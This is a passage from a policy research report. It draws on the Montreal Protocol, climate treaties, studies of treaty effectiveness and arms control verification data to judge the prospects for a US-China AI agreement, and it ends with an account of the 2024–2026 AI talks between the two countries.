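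DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, said the company had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) add a commercial explanation in *There's Money in the Air*. The United States had banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in the 1970s, which left American factories with spare capacity and low profits. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, and only a few companies had the engineering skill to make them. But customers would not pay that price while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont had stopped funding its research on substitutes in the early 1980s. An international limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes. Refrigerator makers could accept the higher price because CFCs were a small part of their costs.

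Profit alone does not explain when DuPont came to support a treaty. Substitutes could have been profitable under a ban in 1980 too, but that year DuPont helped organize an industry alliance against further regulation. By 1986 the ozone hole had made strict American rules look inevitable, and DuPont preferred a treaty that also bound its European competitors and allowed a slower transition. The company did not get everything it wanted, since Congress taxed its windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, and electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for a new DuPont product.

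In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner (2005) argues that companies' technology choices and the ozone rules shaped each other. DuPont's decision to stop production, for example, showed governments that a complete phaseout was practical, two years before they agreed to one. American chemical companies had a similar influence on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Trade limits and money for poorer countries

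A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could have kept making CFCs and attracted factories from countries that had joined. The protocol therefore barred members from buying CFCs from non-members and later from selling CFCs to them. It also restricted trade in products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, non-members lost more suppliers and customers. Every UN member state had joined by 2009.

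Poorer countries had less reason to accept the costs. Industrialized countries used more than 80% of the world's CFCs, but consumption was growing quickly elsewhere, and China and India did not join the protocol at first. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply with its limits. In 1990 richer members also agreed to set up a fund to help them pay for the change, and China and India joined over the next two years. In November 2026, members agreed on a budget of $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money.

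These payments gave governments a reason to comply as well as to join, because a country that broke the rules could lose its funding. The incentive was weaker for individual factories, which could still save money by using a banned gas.

### How air measurements exposed illegal CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used in insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol banned its production worldwide from 2010, with minor exceptions, but old foam goes on leaking it for decades, so scientists expected emissions to fall slowly. In 2018, a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) announced that emissions had risen instead. According to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, emissions in 2014 to 2016 were 25% above the average for 2002 to 2012, an increase of more than 13,000 tonnes a year.

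Scientists first noticed that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, air samples with more CFC-11 also contained more of other industrial gases, which suggested that the source was in eastern Asia. Researchers then used measurements from South Korea and Japan, together with models of the winds, to trace the gas. They attributed at least 40% to 60% of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. There were too few monitoring stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

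Investigators on the ground found factories that used CFC-11. One owner in Shandong told *The New York Times* that the gas was cheaper than the substitutes and that he had learned only the year before that it harmed the atmosphere, according to BusinessGreen's *Mysterious emissions of banned greenhouse gas traced to Chinese factories*. HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* reports that China's environment ministry disputed the scientists' findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and increase penalties.

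Emissions then fell quickly. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, give these estimates:

| Period | Global CFC-11 emissions, tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| 2008–2012 average | 56,000 |
| 2014–2018 average | 69,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 |

Each total could be off by about 10,000 tonnes, but the change from one year to the next is more certain. Emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, give or take 6,000. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% (±30 percentage points) of the decline from the 2014–2017 average. The Covid slowdown does not explain the fall, which came before the pandemic. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports continued progress on a related gas.

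Members of the protocol imposed no trade penalty on China. The case looks closer to what Putnam calls involuntary defection than to a government cheating for its own gain, because small factories broke the rules and the authorities cracked down once outsiders had exposed them. Russia had openly missed its 1996 deadline for ending CFC production, although CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, calls the Chinese case the protocol's first known substantive violation. Other members responded to Russia's breach by restricting its exports and helping to pay for the closure of its factories.

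Air measurements could show that someone was cheating but were less useful for estimating how much. Montzka and colleagues estimate that unreported production of the gas averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. Chinese inspectors found only small amounts. Much of the gas probably went into foam that will leak it for many years. About five years also passed between the start of the rise in emissions and its public discovery. The ozone layer could withstand that delay, but an AI developer might make a lot of progress in the same time.

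Monitoring has since become harder to sustain. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the World Meteorological Organization's warning that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery. At their November 2026 meeting, members of the protocol discussed another mismatch between reported and observed emissions, this time of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. They encouraged countries to share data voluntarily but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations.

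### Kyoto and Paris

In July 1997, while the Kyoto Protocol was still being negotiated, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting developing countries' emissions in the same period. The resolution also opposed signing any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. The protocol agreed in Kyoto that December set no limits for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. In Putnam's terms, American negotiators had agreed to a deal outside their country's win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home.

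Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol and promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level for 2008 to 2012. In 2009 they were about 17% above the 1990 level. Under Kyoto's rules, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty, but it could avoid this by leaving the treaty. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011, and its environment minister said staying would have meant spending about C$14 billion on emissions credits. The withdrawal took effect a year later, without penalty.

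The 2015 Paris Agreement requires much less of its members. Each government chooses its own target and must report on its progress, but has no legal duty to meet the target. A committee can examine a country's compliance but cannot impose penalties. This design let President Obama join without a Senate vote, and negotiators changed "shall" to "should" at the last minute to avoid one.

Joining the Paris Agreement without Congress made it easy for the United States to leave. President Trump withdrew in November 2020, President Biden rejoined in February 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. That month Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved. US membership in an AI agreement could be just as short-lived if a president joined without Congress, and even the Senate's approval might not protect it.

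### Lobbying on the 2009 climate bill

The United States came closest to a national limit on greenhouse gases with the Waxman-Markey bill. It would have capped total emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed it narrowly in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019), by economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, estimates how much lobbying reduced the bill's chances of becoming law.

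Meng and Rode first estimated which companies would gain or lose from the bill. At the time, traders could bet on whether Congress would pass such a law, so the market price gave a running estimate of the odds. They compared changes in these odds with changes in companies' share prices. For example, if the odds rose by 10 percentage points and a company's shares fell by 0.5% for no other apparent reason, that would imply that a rise in the odds from 0% to 100% would cost the company about 5% of its value. They then matched these estimates with companies' lobbying records and used a model of competition between lobbyists to calculate what would have happened if nobody had lobbied.

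Lobbying lowered the Waxman–Markey climate bill's chance of passage from 55% to 42%, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* by EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago. EPIC also notes that firms expected to gain from the bill spent more on lobbying than those expected to lose, but had less influence on the outcome. Meng and Rode estimated that the 13-point drop amounted to $60 billion in expected climate damage.

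Nobody can observe the 55% directly, so the estimate depends on the model. According to Skeptical Science's *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, Meng and Rode could not establish why the opponents' lobbying worked better, but suggested that the opponents might have been better organized or better informed. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied federal energy legislation from 2007 and 2008 and found that lobbying had only a very small effect on whether a policy became law. Both results can be right, because Kang's is an average over many policies, while Waxman-Markey was a major bill with close odds. Kang also estimated that companies earned an average return of more than 130% on their lobbying, so even small effects can make it worthwhile.

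### Why large environmental treaties tend to be shallow

Besides domestic opposition, treaties face the problem of free riding. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett examined how many countries would stay in a treaty if each could leave whenever it liked. He found that, in general, a treaty can keep many members only when full cooperation would gain them little compared with acting alone. When the gains are large, countries are more tempted to leave and benefit from the others' efforts.

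A simple version of the model has ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution cut is worth 1 to every country, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because any further cut would cost it more than it would gain. In a treaty with k members, each member takes the benefits to all k into account and so cuts k units.

If all ten countries join, each cuts 10 units, for a total of 100. Each gets 100 in benefits and pays 50 in costs, for a net benefit of 50, compared with 9.5 without a treaty. If one country leaves and cuts only 1 unit, the other nine cut 9 units each, and the total falls to 82. The country that left loses 18 in benefits but saves 49.5 in costs. Others have the same incentive to leave until only three members remain. A member that left then would lose 4 in benefits and save 4 in costs, so it would gain nothing by leaving. With three members,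 the ten countries cut a total of 16 units instead of 100.

Governments can keep more countries in a treaty by asking less of each, which is roughly what they did in the Paris Agreement. This resembles Downs and colleagues' point that good compliance may only mean that a treaty is shallow. In this model, however, the only deterrent to leaving is that the remaining members would make smaller cuts.

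In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a further penalty. Members of his club would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In the ten-country example, a penalty of more than 31.5 on any country that left would keep everyone in. In Nordhaus's own model, which divided the world into 15 regions, no treaty with substantial emissions cuts was stable without penalties. Tariffs of a few percent could sustain broad membership at moderate carbon prices, but even a 10% tariff was not enough at the highest price he tested.

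The Montreal Protocol's trade limits worked on a similar principle, but they covered only a small group of products. Tariffs on all of a country's exports would be far more disruptive and could provoke retaliation. Governments would probably have to change world trade rules to allow them. A new club would also struggle to start, since its tariffs would matter little to outsiders until it had some large members.

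### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Fear of a catastrophe could make countries more willing to cooperate, but this may depend on whether they know what would trigger it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with groups of people playing for money. Most groups avoided catastrophe when players knew the threshold for it. Uncertainty about how much damage it would do made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain where the threshold was.

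In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg then varied the amount of uncertainty about the threshold for avoiding a loss. Each of the ten players in a group could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each player in the group. If the group's total fell below the threshold, every player lost €15. Players could make non-binding proposals and pledges beforehand. When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, the group could reach it if each player contributed 15, at a cost of €6 each.

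A selfish player's incentive to contribute depends on how uncertain the threshold is. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, one more chip within that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by about 1 percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the person who buys it, plus the usual €0.05. An expensive chip therefore costs its buyer €1 and returns only €0.20, although it is worth €2 to the group. If the range is only 145 to 155, the same chip reduces the risk by about 10 points and returns €1.55, so even a selfish player should buy it.

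| Possible threshold, in chips | Return to the buyer of an extra €1 chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the deciding chip | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

With these figures, the game changes from an assurance game to a prisoner's dilemma when the range is about 16 chips wide, and the groups' results fit that prediction.

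Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested a similar problem over ten rounds, so players could respond to one another. Groups of six had to contribute enough money to a common account or lose 90% of what they had left. Nine out of ten groups contributed the required $120 when they knew the threshold, but only three out of ten contributed that much when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Of the groups that learned halfway through that the range was really $108 to $132, seven out of ten reached $120. This warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with so few groups, the difference in success rates could have been due to chance.

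Hurlstone and colleagues also note that when the threshold is uncertain in experiments of this kind, players pledge less than they have proposed for the group, and then contribute less than they pledged. They compare this to the Paris Agreement, where governments' pledges fell short of their collective goal. The players were mostly students risking small sums, with no power to punish one another, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often governments would succeed. According to Science 2.0, Barrett concluded that climate negotiators should put more effort into trade restrictions or technology standards.

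### What AI has in common with ozone and climate

Advanced AI, like CFCs, has few suppliers. A small number of American and Chinese companies train the most capable models, and one manufacturer in Taiwan makes most of the best chips. Governments could therefore regulate a few large companies instead of millions of users. Limits on chip sales to countries outside a treaty could work like the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with non-members, though they would work less well against China as its own chip industry grows.

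AI companies have no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes. DuPont was giving up an old product with thin profits, whereas a limit on frontier AI would restrict the products these companies expect to drive their growth. A leading developer might still welcome a freeze that kept its competitors behind, and makers of monitoring equipment would gain customers. But the Waxman-Markey case suggests that support from the likely winners may not be enough, even if they spend more on lobbying than the losers.

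The evidence that AI is dangerous resembles the evidence on climate change more than the evidence on ozone. Researchers disagree about whether more capable AI would escape human control, and nobody knows what level of capability would make that likely. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that uncertainty about this threshold could harm cooperation more than disagreement over how bad the outcome would be. A serious accident might alarm governments as the ozone hole did, but they might still not know where the threshold was.

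Governments could agree on a limit of their own, such as a maximum amount of compute for training a model, which would give them a clear line to monitor. But a state that thought the real danger began well above the limit would still be tempted to exceed it. The Paris Agreement also has a clear temperature goal, yet countries have not pledged enough to meet it.

The small number of countries involved is an advantage, because large treaties are fragile in Barrett's model. A deal between the United States and China could cover most frontier AI development, and each would bear a large share of the consequences if the deal broke down. It might also encourage other countries to act. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, note that many people believe the joint US-China climate announcement before the Paris conference had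 this effect.

However, a small AI treaty would be more vulnerable to outsiders than a small climate treaty. A country that stays out of a climate agreement adds emissions, but the members' cuts still reduce warming. If one outsider built an AI system that nobody could control, the members' restraint might not protect anyone.

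## What studies of many treaties show

Case studies can show in detail how a treaty worked, but the best-documented treaties may be unusual. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues at York University in Toronto published the first systematic review of whether treaties achieve their aims. They searched 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Team member Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. The analysis covered 53 treaties, each among more than two countries.

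### Which treaties had measurable effects

The studies measured outcomes as different as child labor and trade. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, explain that the team put them on a common scale by converting each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). For example, a study finding that a treaty cut pollution by 10%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, would have a Z-statistic of 1, so the result could easily be chance. A study finding that an agreement raised trade by 2%, with a standard error of half a percentage point, would have a Z-statistic of 4, so the result is very unlikely to be chance, although the effect is smaller.

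On this scale, trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security had no statistically significant effect on average, either because they did not work or because there are too few rigorous studies to detect their effects. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child did worst, with studies linking it to more child labor and worse human rights practices, perhaps because repressive governments sign it for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring it.

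Poirier told Nautilus that trade treaties worked whether or not they contained formal penalties. One likely reason is that each member can punish a cheat on its own. A government can retaliate against a tariff by imposing one, but it gains nothing by torturing people because another government does. Reciprocity cannot be the whole explanation, because states can also respond to a rival's missiles by building their own, yet security treaties showed no clear effect. Trade is also unusually easy to study because customs offices record it constantly, and more data produce larger Z-statistics even if the effect stays the same size.

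Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only feature of treaty design associated with better results. These mechanisms let a court, committee or other legal authority impose a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion from treaty bodies. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The team's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had listed enforcement as a planned comparison, so the researchers probably did not pick out this result after seeing the data. But the protocol defined enforcement more broadly than the review did, including "naming and shaming".

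The finding is a correlation, so penalties may not be the cause. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make penalties look more effective than they are. Or negotiators may add penalties to the treaties governments are most tempted to break, as Downs and colleagues would expect, which would make penalties look less effective than they are.

### When states join treaties they would obey anyway

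Comparisons between members and non-members have a similar problem. Suppose 100 states consider a treaty banning a weapon. Sixty have no interest in the weapon and 40 want it. At first, 55 of the uninterested states join, along with five that want the weapon but join for the good publicity.

| | Members that comply | Non-members without the weapon | States the treaty restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
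| The treaty has no effect | 55 of 60 (92%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 0 |
| It restrains four of the five reluctant members | 59 of 60 (98%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 4 |
| All 100 states join, and it restrains 30 of the 40 that want the weapon | 90 of 100 (90%) | No non-members | 30 |

Even if the treaty has no effect, members are 79 percentage points more likely than non-members to go without the weapon. The treaty that restrains 30 states has the lowest compliance rate because it attracted states that were tempted to cheat.

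Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as a country's wealth, but some reasons for joining a treaty are hidden. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested how much these hidden reasons matter by studying a promise that members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can make not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. An earlier study by Beth Simmons had found that countries that made the promise were up to 27% less likely to impose such restrictions. But much of the change came before countries signed. Starting about four years earlier, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF usually encouraged countries to sign only once they had removed most of their restrictions.

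These countries might have been building a good reputation because they planned to sign. Von Stein doubts this, partly because restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after signing. Her statistical model estimates which countries sign and, separately for signatories and non-signatories, which impose restrictions. It allows unobserved causes of signing to also affect whether a country imposes restrictions. Countries with stronger unobserved reasons to sign were also less likely to impose restrictions, with a correlation of −0.53 among signatories. Once she took this into account, the promise itself had little effect on restrictions.

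Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both attract well-behaved states and restrain them. They objected that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about how the hidden causes are distributed, which is a fair objection because nobody can observe those causes to check. The timing of the change is harder to dismiss because it appears in the raw data.

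Hoffman's team found the largest effects when states signed a treaty, much smaller ones at ratification and none when the treaty entered into force. Hoffman and Poirier suggest that the negotiations themselves change how governments behave, but the same pattern would appear if governments changed their policies for other reasons and then signed.

### How reliable the underlying studies are

In *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) give a reason to doubt many of the studies that a review like Hoffman's combines. They took 16 published studies of outcomes with little or no connection to trade policy, such as torture and literacy, and added membership in the GATT or the WTO to the statistical models. Membership looked significant in about 34% of their 94 tests, compared with the 10% or so expected by chance alone. For example, it seemed to raise life expectancy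 by about 2%.

Some of these effects could be real, since trade can make a country richer. Chaudoin and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a treaty that regulates trade in endangered plants and animals. Joining it seemed to cut infant mortality by 8.1%. The usual statistical corrections for hidden causes did not solve the problem, and some made it worse.

Hoffman's team could not remove such errors by combining more studies, because many of the studies share them. Two of the largest benefits the review found for social and civil liberties came from the GATT, which seemed to reduce child labor and ease migration. The placebo tests cast doubt on results of this kind. The poor results for human rights treaties may be more trustworthy, because the states most willing to comply usually join first, which should make a treaty look more effective than it is. Some newer studies find that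 human rights improve after ratification, but Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, argue that these improvements may reflect long-term trends.

For security treaties, the error could be in either direction. States that face the most dangerous rivals may be the most eager to sign an arms agreement, just as sick people are the most likely to take medicine. Arms agreements would then seem to be associated with danger.

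### Who inspects whom

Researchers have also compiled a large record of what arms control treaties provide for, regardless of their effects. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database of agreements since 1817 that researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden first released in 2024. Several teams analyzed the database at a two-day event in April 2026, so their findings are best read as quick counts.

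*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 verification mechanisms, such as a right to inspect a site, in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same 99 mechanisms but counts 31 treaties. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other for 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more members, the parties inspected each other for 53% of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty carried out inspections for 26%, and an existing outside body did so for 21%.

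A treaty with 190 members has almost 18,000 pairs of states, far too many for each pair to arrange mutual inspections. A shared inspectorate avoids the need for these arrangements, and its findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. It also has permanent staff who can run equipment between visits. Leklem and Maheshwari found that shared inspectorates used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. Examples include the IAEA's cameras and seals and the nuclear test ban treaty organization's worldwide network of 337 monitoring facilities.

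In the dataset, all ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, such as satellites, and all seven bans on concealment come from bilateral treaties. The coding seems incomplete, though, because the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed, also forbids such interference. One treaty can also contribute several mechanisms, so these comparisons rest on fewer than 99 separate cases.

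International bodies carry out 9 of the 13 mechanisms for investigating a challenge to a state's compliance, but only 21% of all mechanisms in the dataset. States may prefer a neutral inspector when they accuse one another. However, the dataset counts the rights written into treaties, whether or not states use them. No state requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention in its first 25 years.

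*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, including inspectors' access and whether inspections are automatic. START I scored 59, New START 57 and the INF Treaty 54, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons averaged about 14 points higher than the others. The paper attributes the highest scores mainly to politics between Washington and Moscow, which had equal reason and ability to demand inspections. The ranking depends heavily on how the paper weighted the features. The Antarctic Treaty scored 17, below the Biological Weapons Convention, although it lets members inspect any station in Antarctica at any time.

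### Unratified, expired and broken treaties

*Signed but Not Sealed* (Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence in the same database that verification puts governments off ratification. The number of verification mechanisms in a treaty had no significant relationship with the share of signatories that failed to ratify it. If anything, that share was slightly smaller for treaties with more mechanisms.

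Selection bias also limits this result, because negotiators often remove unacceptable inspections before anyone signs, as the Reagan administration did with the INF Treaty. The inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention was never signed, so it cannot count as a failure to ratify. Sánchez García and colleagues conclude that domestic politics probably explains most of the gap. They base this on individual cases and earlier research, because their data do not measure domestic politics.

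*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 40% of 128 arms control agreements have no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The INF Treaty has since collapsed and New START has expired. Tefera and colleagues argue that strong verification needs a moment when rivals both trust each other and feel highly vulnerable. The end of the Cold War fits, but it is only one case. The drop after the 1990s may also have happened because negotiators had fewer obvious weapons left to cover.

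None of these figures shows how often states break arms control treaties. The Alva Myrdal Centre's datasets cover agreements, weapons and facilities, verification mechanisms and links between agreements. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists agreements that states have proposed since 1945, with the dates when any were signed or took effect. That list could show how many proposals failed, but not how many treaties states violated. A count of violations would also be hard to interpret, because it would include only detected violations. A treaty with better monitoring could have a worse record because its inspectors caught more cheating.

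### What averages can say about an AI treaty

Hoffman's results are a reasonable starting point for judging a proposal. The average record of treaties that rely on voluntary reports and have no penalties is a reason to expect little from an AI treaty of that kind. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the review for the view that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. In the review, however, trade treaties worked without formal penalties, and penalties were associated with better results in other fields, so the findings do not imply that a treaty must meet both conditions.

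The averages also hide successes. Environmental treaties have no significant effect on average, but the Montreal Protocol succeeded. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) credits its success, and that of the oil tanker rules, to limits on trade and access to ports. The averages also combine different kinds of problems. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* describes how problems can be divided into "benign" ones, where states want the same thing, and "malign" ones, where their interests conflict. An average over both kinds cannot show which kind AI is.

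An agreement between only the United States and China would fall outside Hoffman's sample, as the INF Treaty and New START do. Poirier told Nautilus that treaties with fewer than about five countries seemed to have larger effects. That is mildly encouraging for a small AI agreement, but small groups may do better because their members already agree, whereas the United States and China are rivals.

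Most of these studies also give every country the same weight. In the example of 100 states, the treaty could have a 98% compliance rate and still fail if the only country able to build the weapon broke it. An AI treaty could have the same problem because few countries can train the most capable models. Researchers would also struggle to measure its effect. Even with 31 years of data on up to 133 countries, Von Stein could not settle whether a promise about currency restrictions had changed what governments did.

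## What governments have agreed on AI and what they fear

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on the systems it could build. Some other reported agreements are known only from one government's statements. The dangers the two governments describe only partly overlap.

### From Geneva to Lima

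American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Unofficial meetings had prepared the way. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* notes that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing had brought experts together since 2019. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Diplomats tend to use "candid" when they have disagreed. American officials had raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials had complained about American restrictions on their industry.

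In Lima that November, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, but it included no way to check compliance. According to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate, and success was uncertain because talks with Washington on the subject would put some distance between China and Russia. Neither side probably gave up much, since neither was known to want AI to launch its missiles.

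The talks lapsed for more than a year after the change of U.S. president. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), one person who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks says the team "didn't seem particularly interested".

### The three summits of 2026

Interest revived in the spring. In April the American developer Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Mythos, because of its hacking ability. Officials quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* said alarm about Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions of an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The two leaders agreed there that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, and China's foreign ministry confirmed this a few days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*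 (2026).

Researchers read the Beijing summit differently. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, judged that it had helped to make talks on AI between China and the United States more pragmatic. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found "a mutually useful ambiguity". Washington promoted business deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine, and they meant different things by the "strategic stability" that both claimed.

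In July Reuters reported plans for a first session of US-China AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington. The agenda would include the risks of frontier models and the tensions caused by competition over them, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the session took place in September, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails.

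Trump said on September 24, the day he received Xi at the White House, that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). That was at best a partial account, since The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the summit to keep AI under human control. Even so, both governments had announced by September 26 that they had established the dialogue and would create an incident channel.

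Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. In Shenzhen, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He said regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xi told Trump that the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks and make sure humans always control it, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

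### What both governments confirmed

The September announcements are the firmest evidence, because each government published its own list. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American one. The two lists describe the dialogue and the channel in nearly the same words.

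| Reported agreement | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| A channel for AI incidents | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Calling the technology "super intelligence" | White House says both agreed | Official list uses "AI" |
| Jointly preventing "misuse and abuse of AI" | Not in the White House's sentences on AI | Foreign minister says both leaders agreed |
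| Human involvement in military decisions | Treasury secretary says both leaders agreed | Xi's published remarks mention human control of AI in general |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump opposed global rules the same day | Not in the published account |

The claim about misuse comes from Foreign Minister Wang Yi, whose briefing after the September visit appears in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Washington would have little reason to dispute it. The "minimum guardrails" are more doubtful. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on them in Shenzhen, but neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's description of the results supports the phrase, so the guardrails should not be counted as an agreement.

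Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

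Both militaries could probably accept such a sentence without changing anything. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it allows a weapon that senior officials have reviewed to select and attack targets without a further human decision. China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons in UN talks, but it has defined the unacceptable ones so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. One of its criteria is that nobody can switch the weapon off once it starts. A general who orders a swarm of drones to destroy any tank in a valley is "involved", but the two leaders have not defined their terms, so it is unclear whether he is involved enough.

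The dialogue between the US and China is real but limited. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Both governments had scheduled another session for November, but neither Xinhua's report on Shenzhen nor Bessent's interview afterward mentions one. Officials may have met without publicity.

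### What the incident channel lacks

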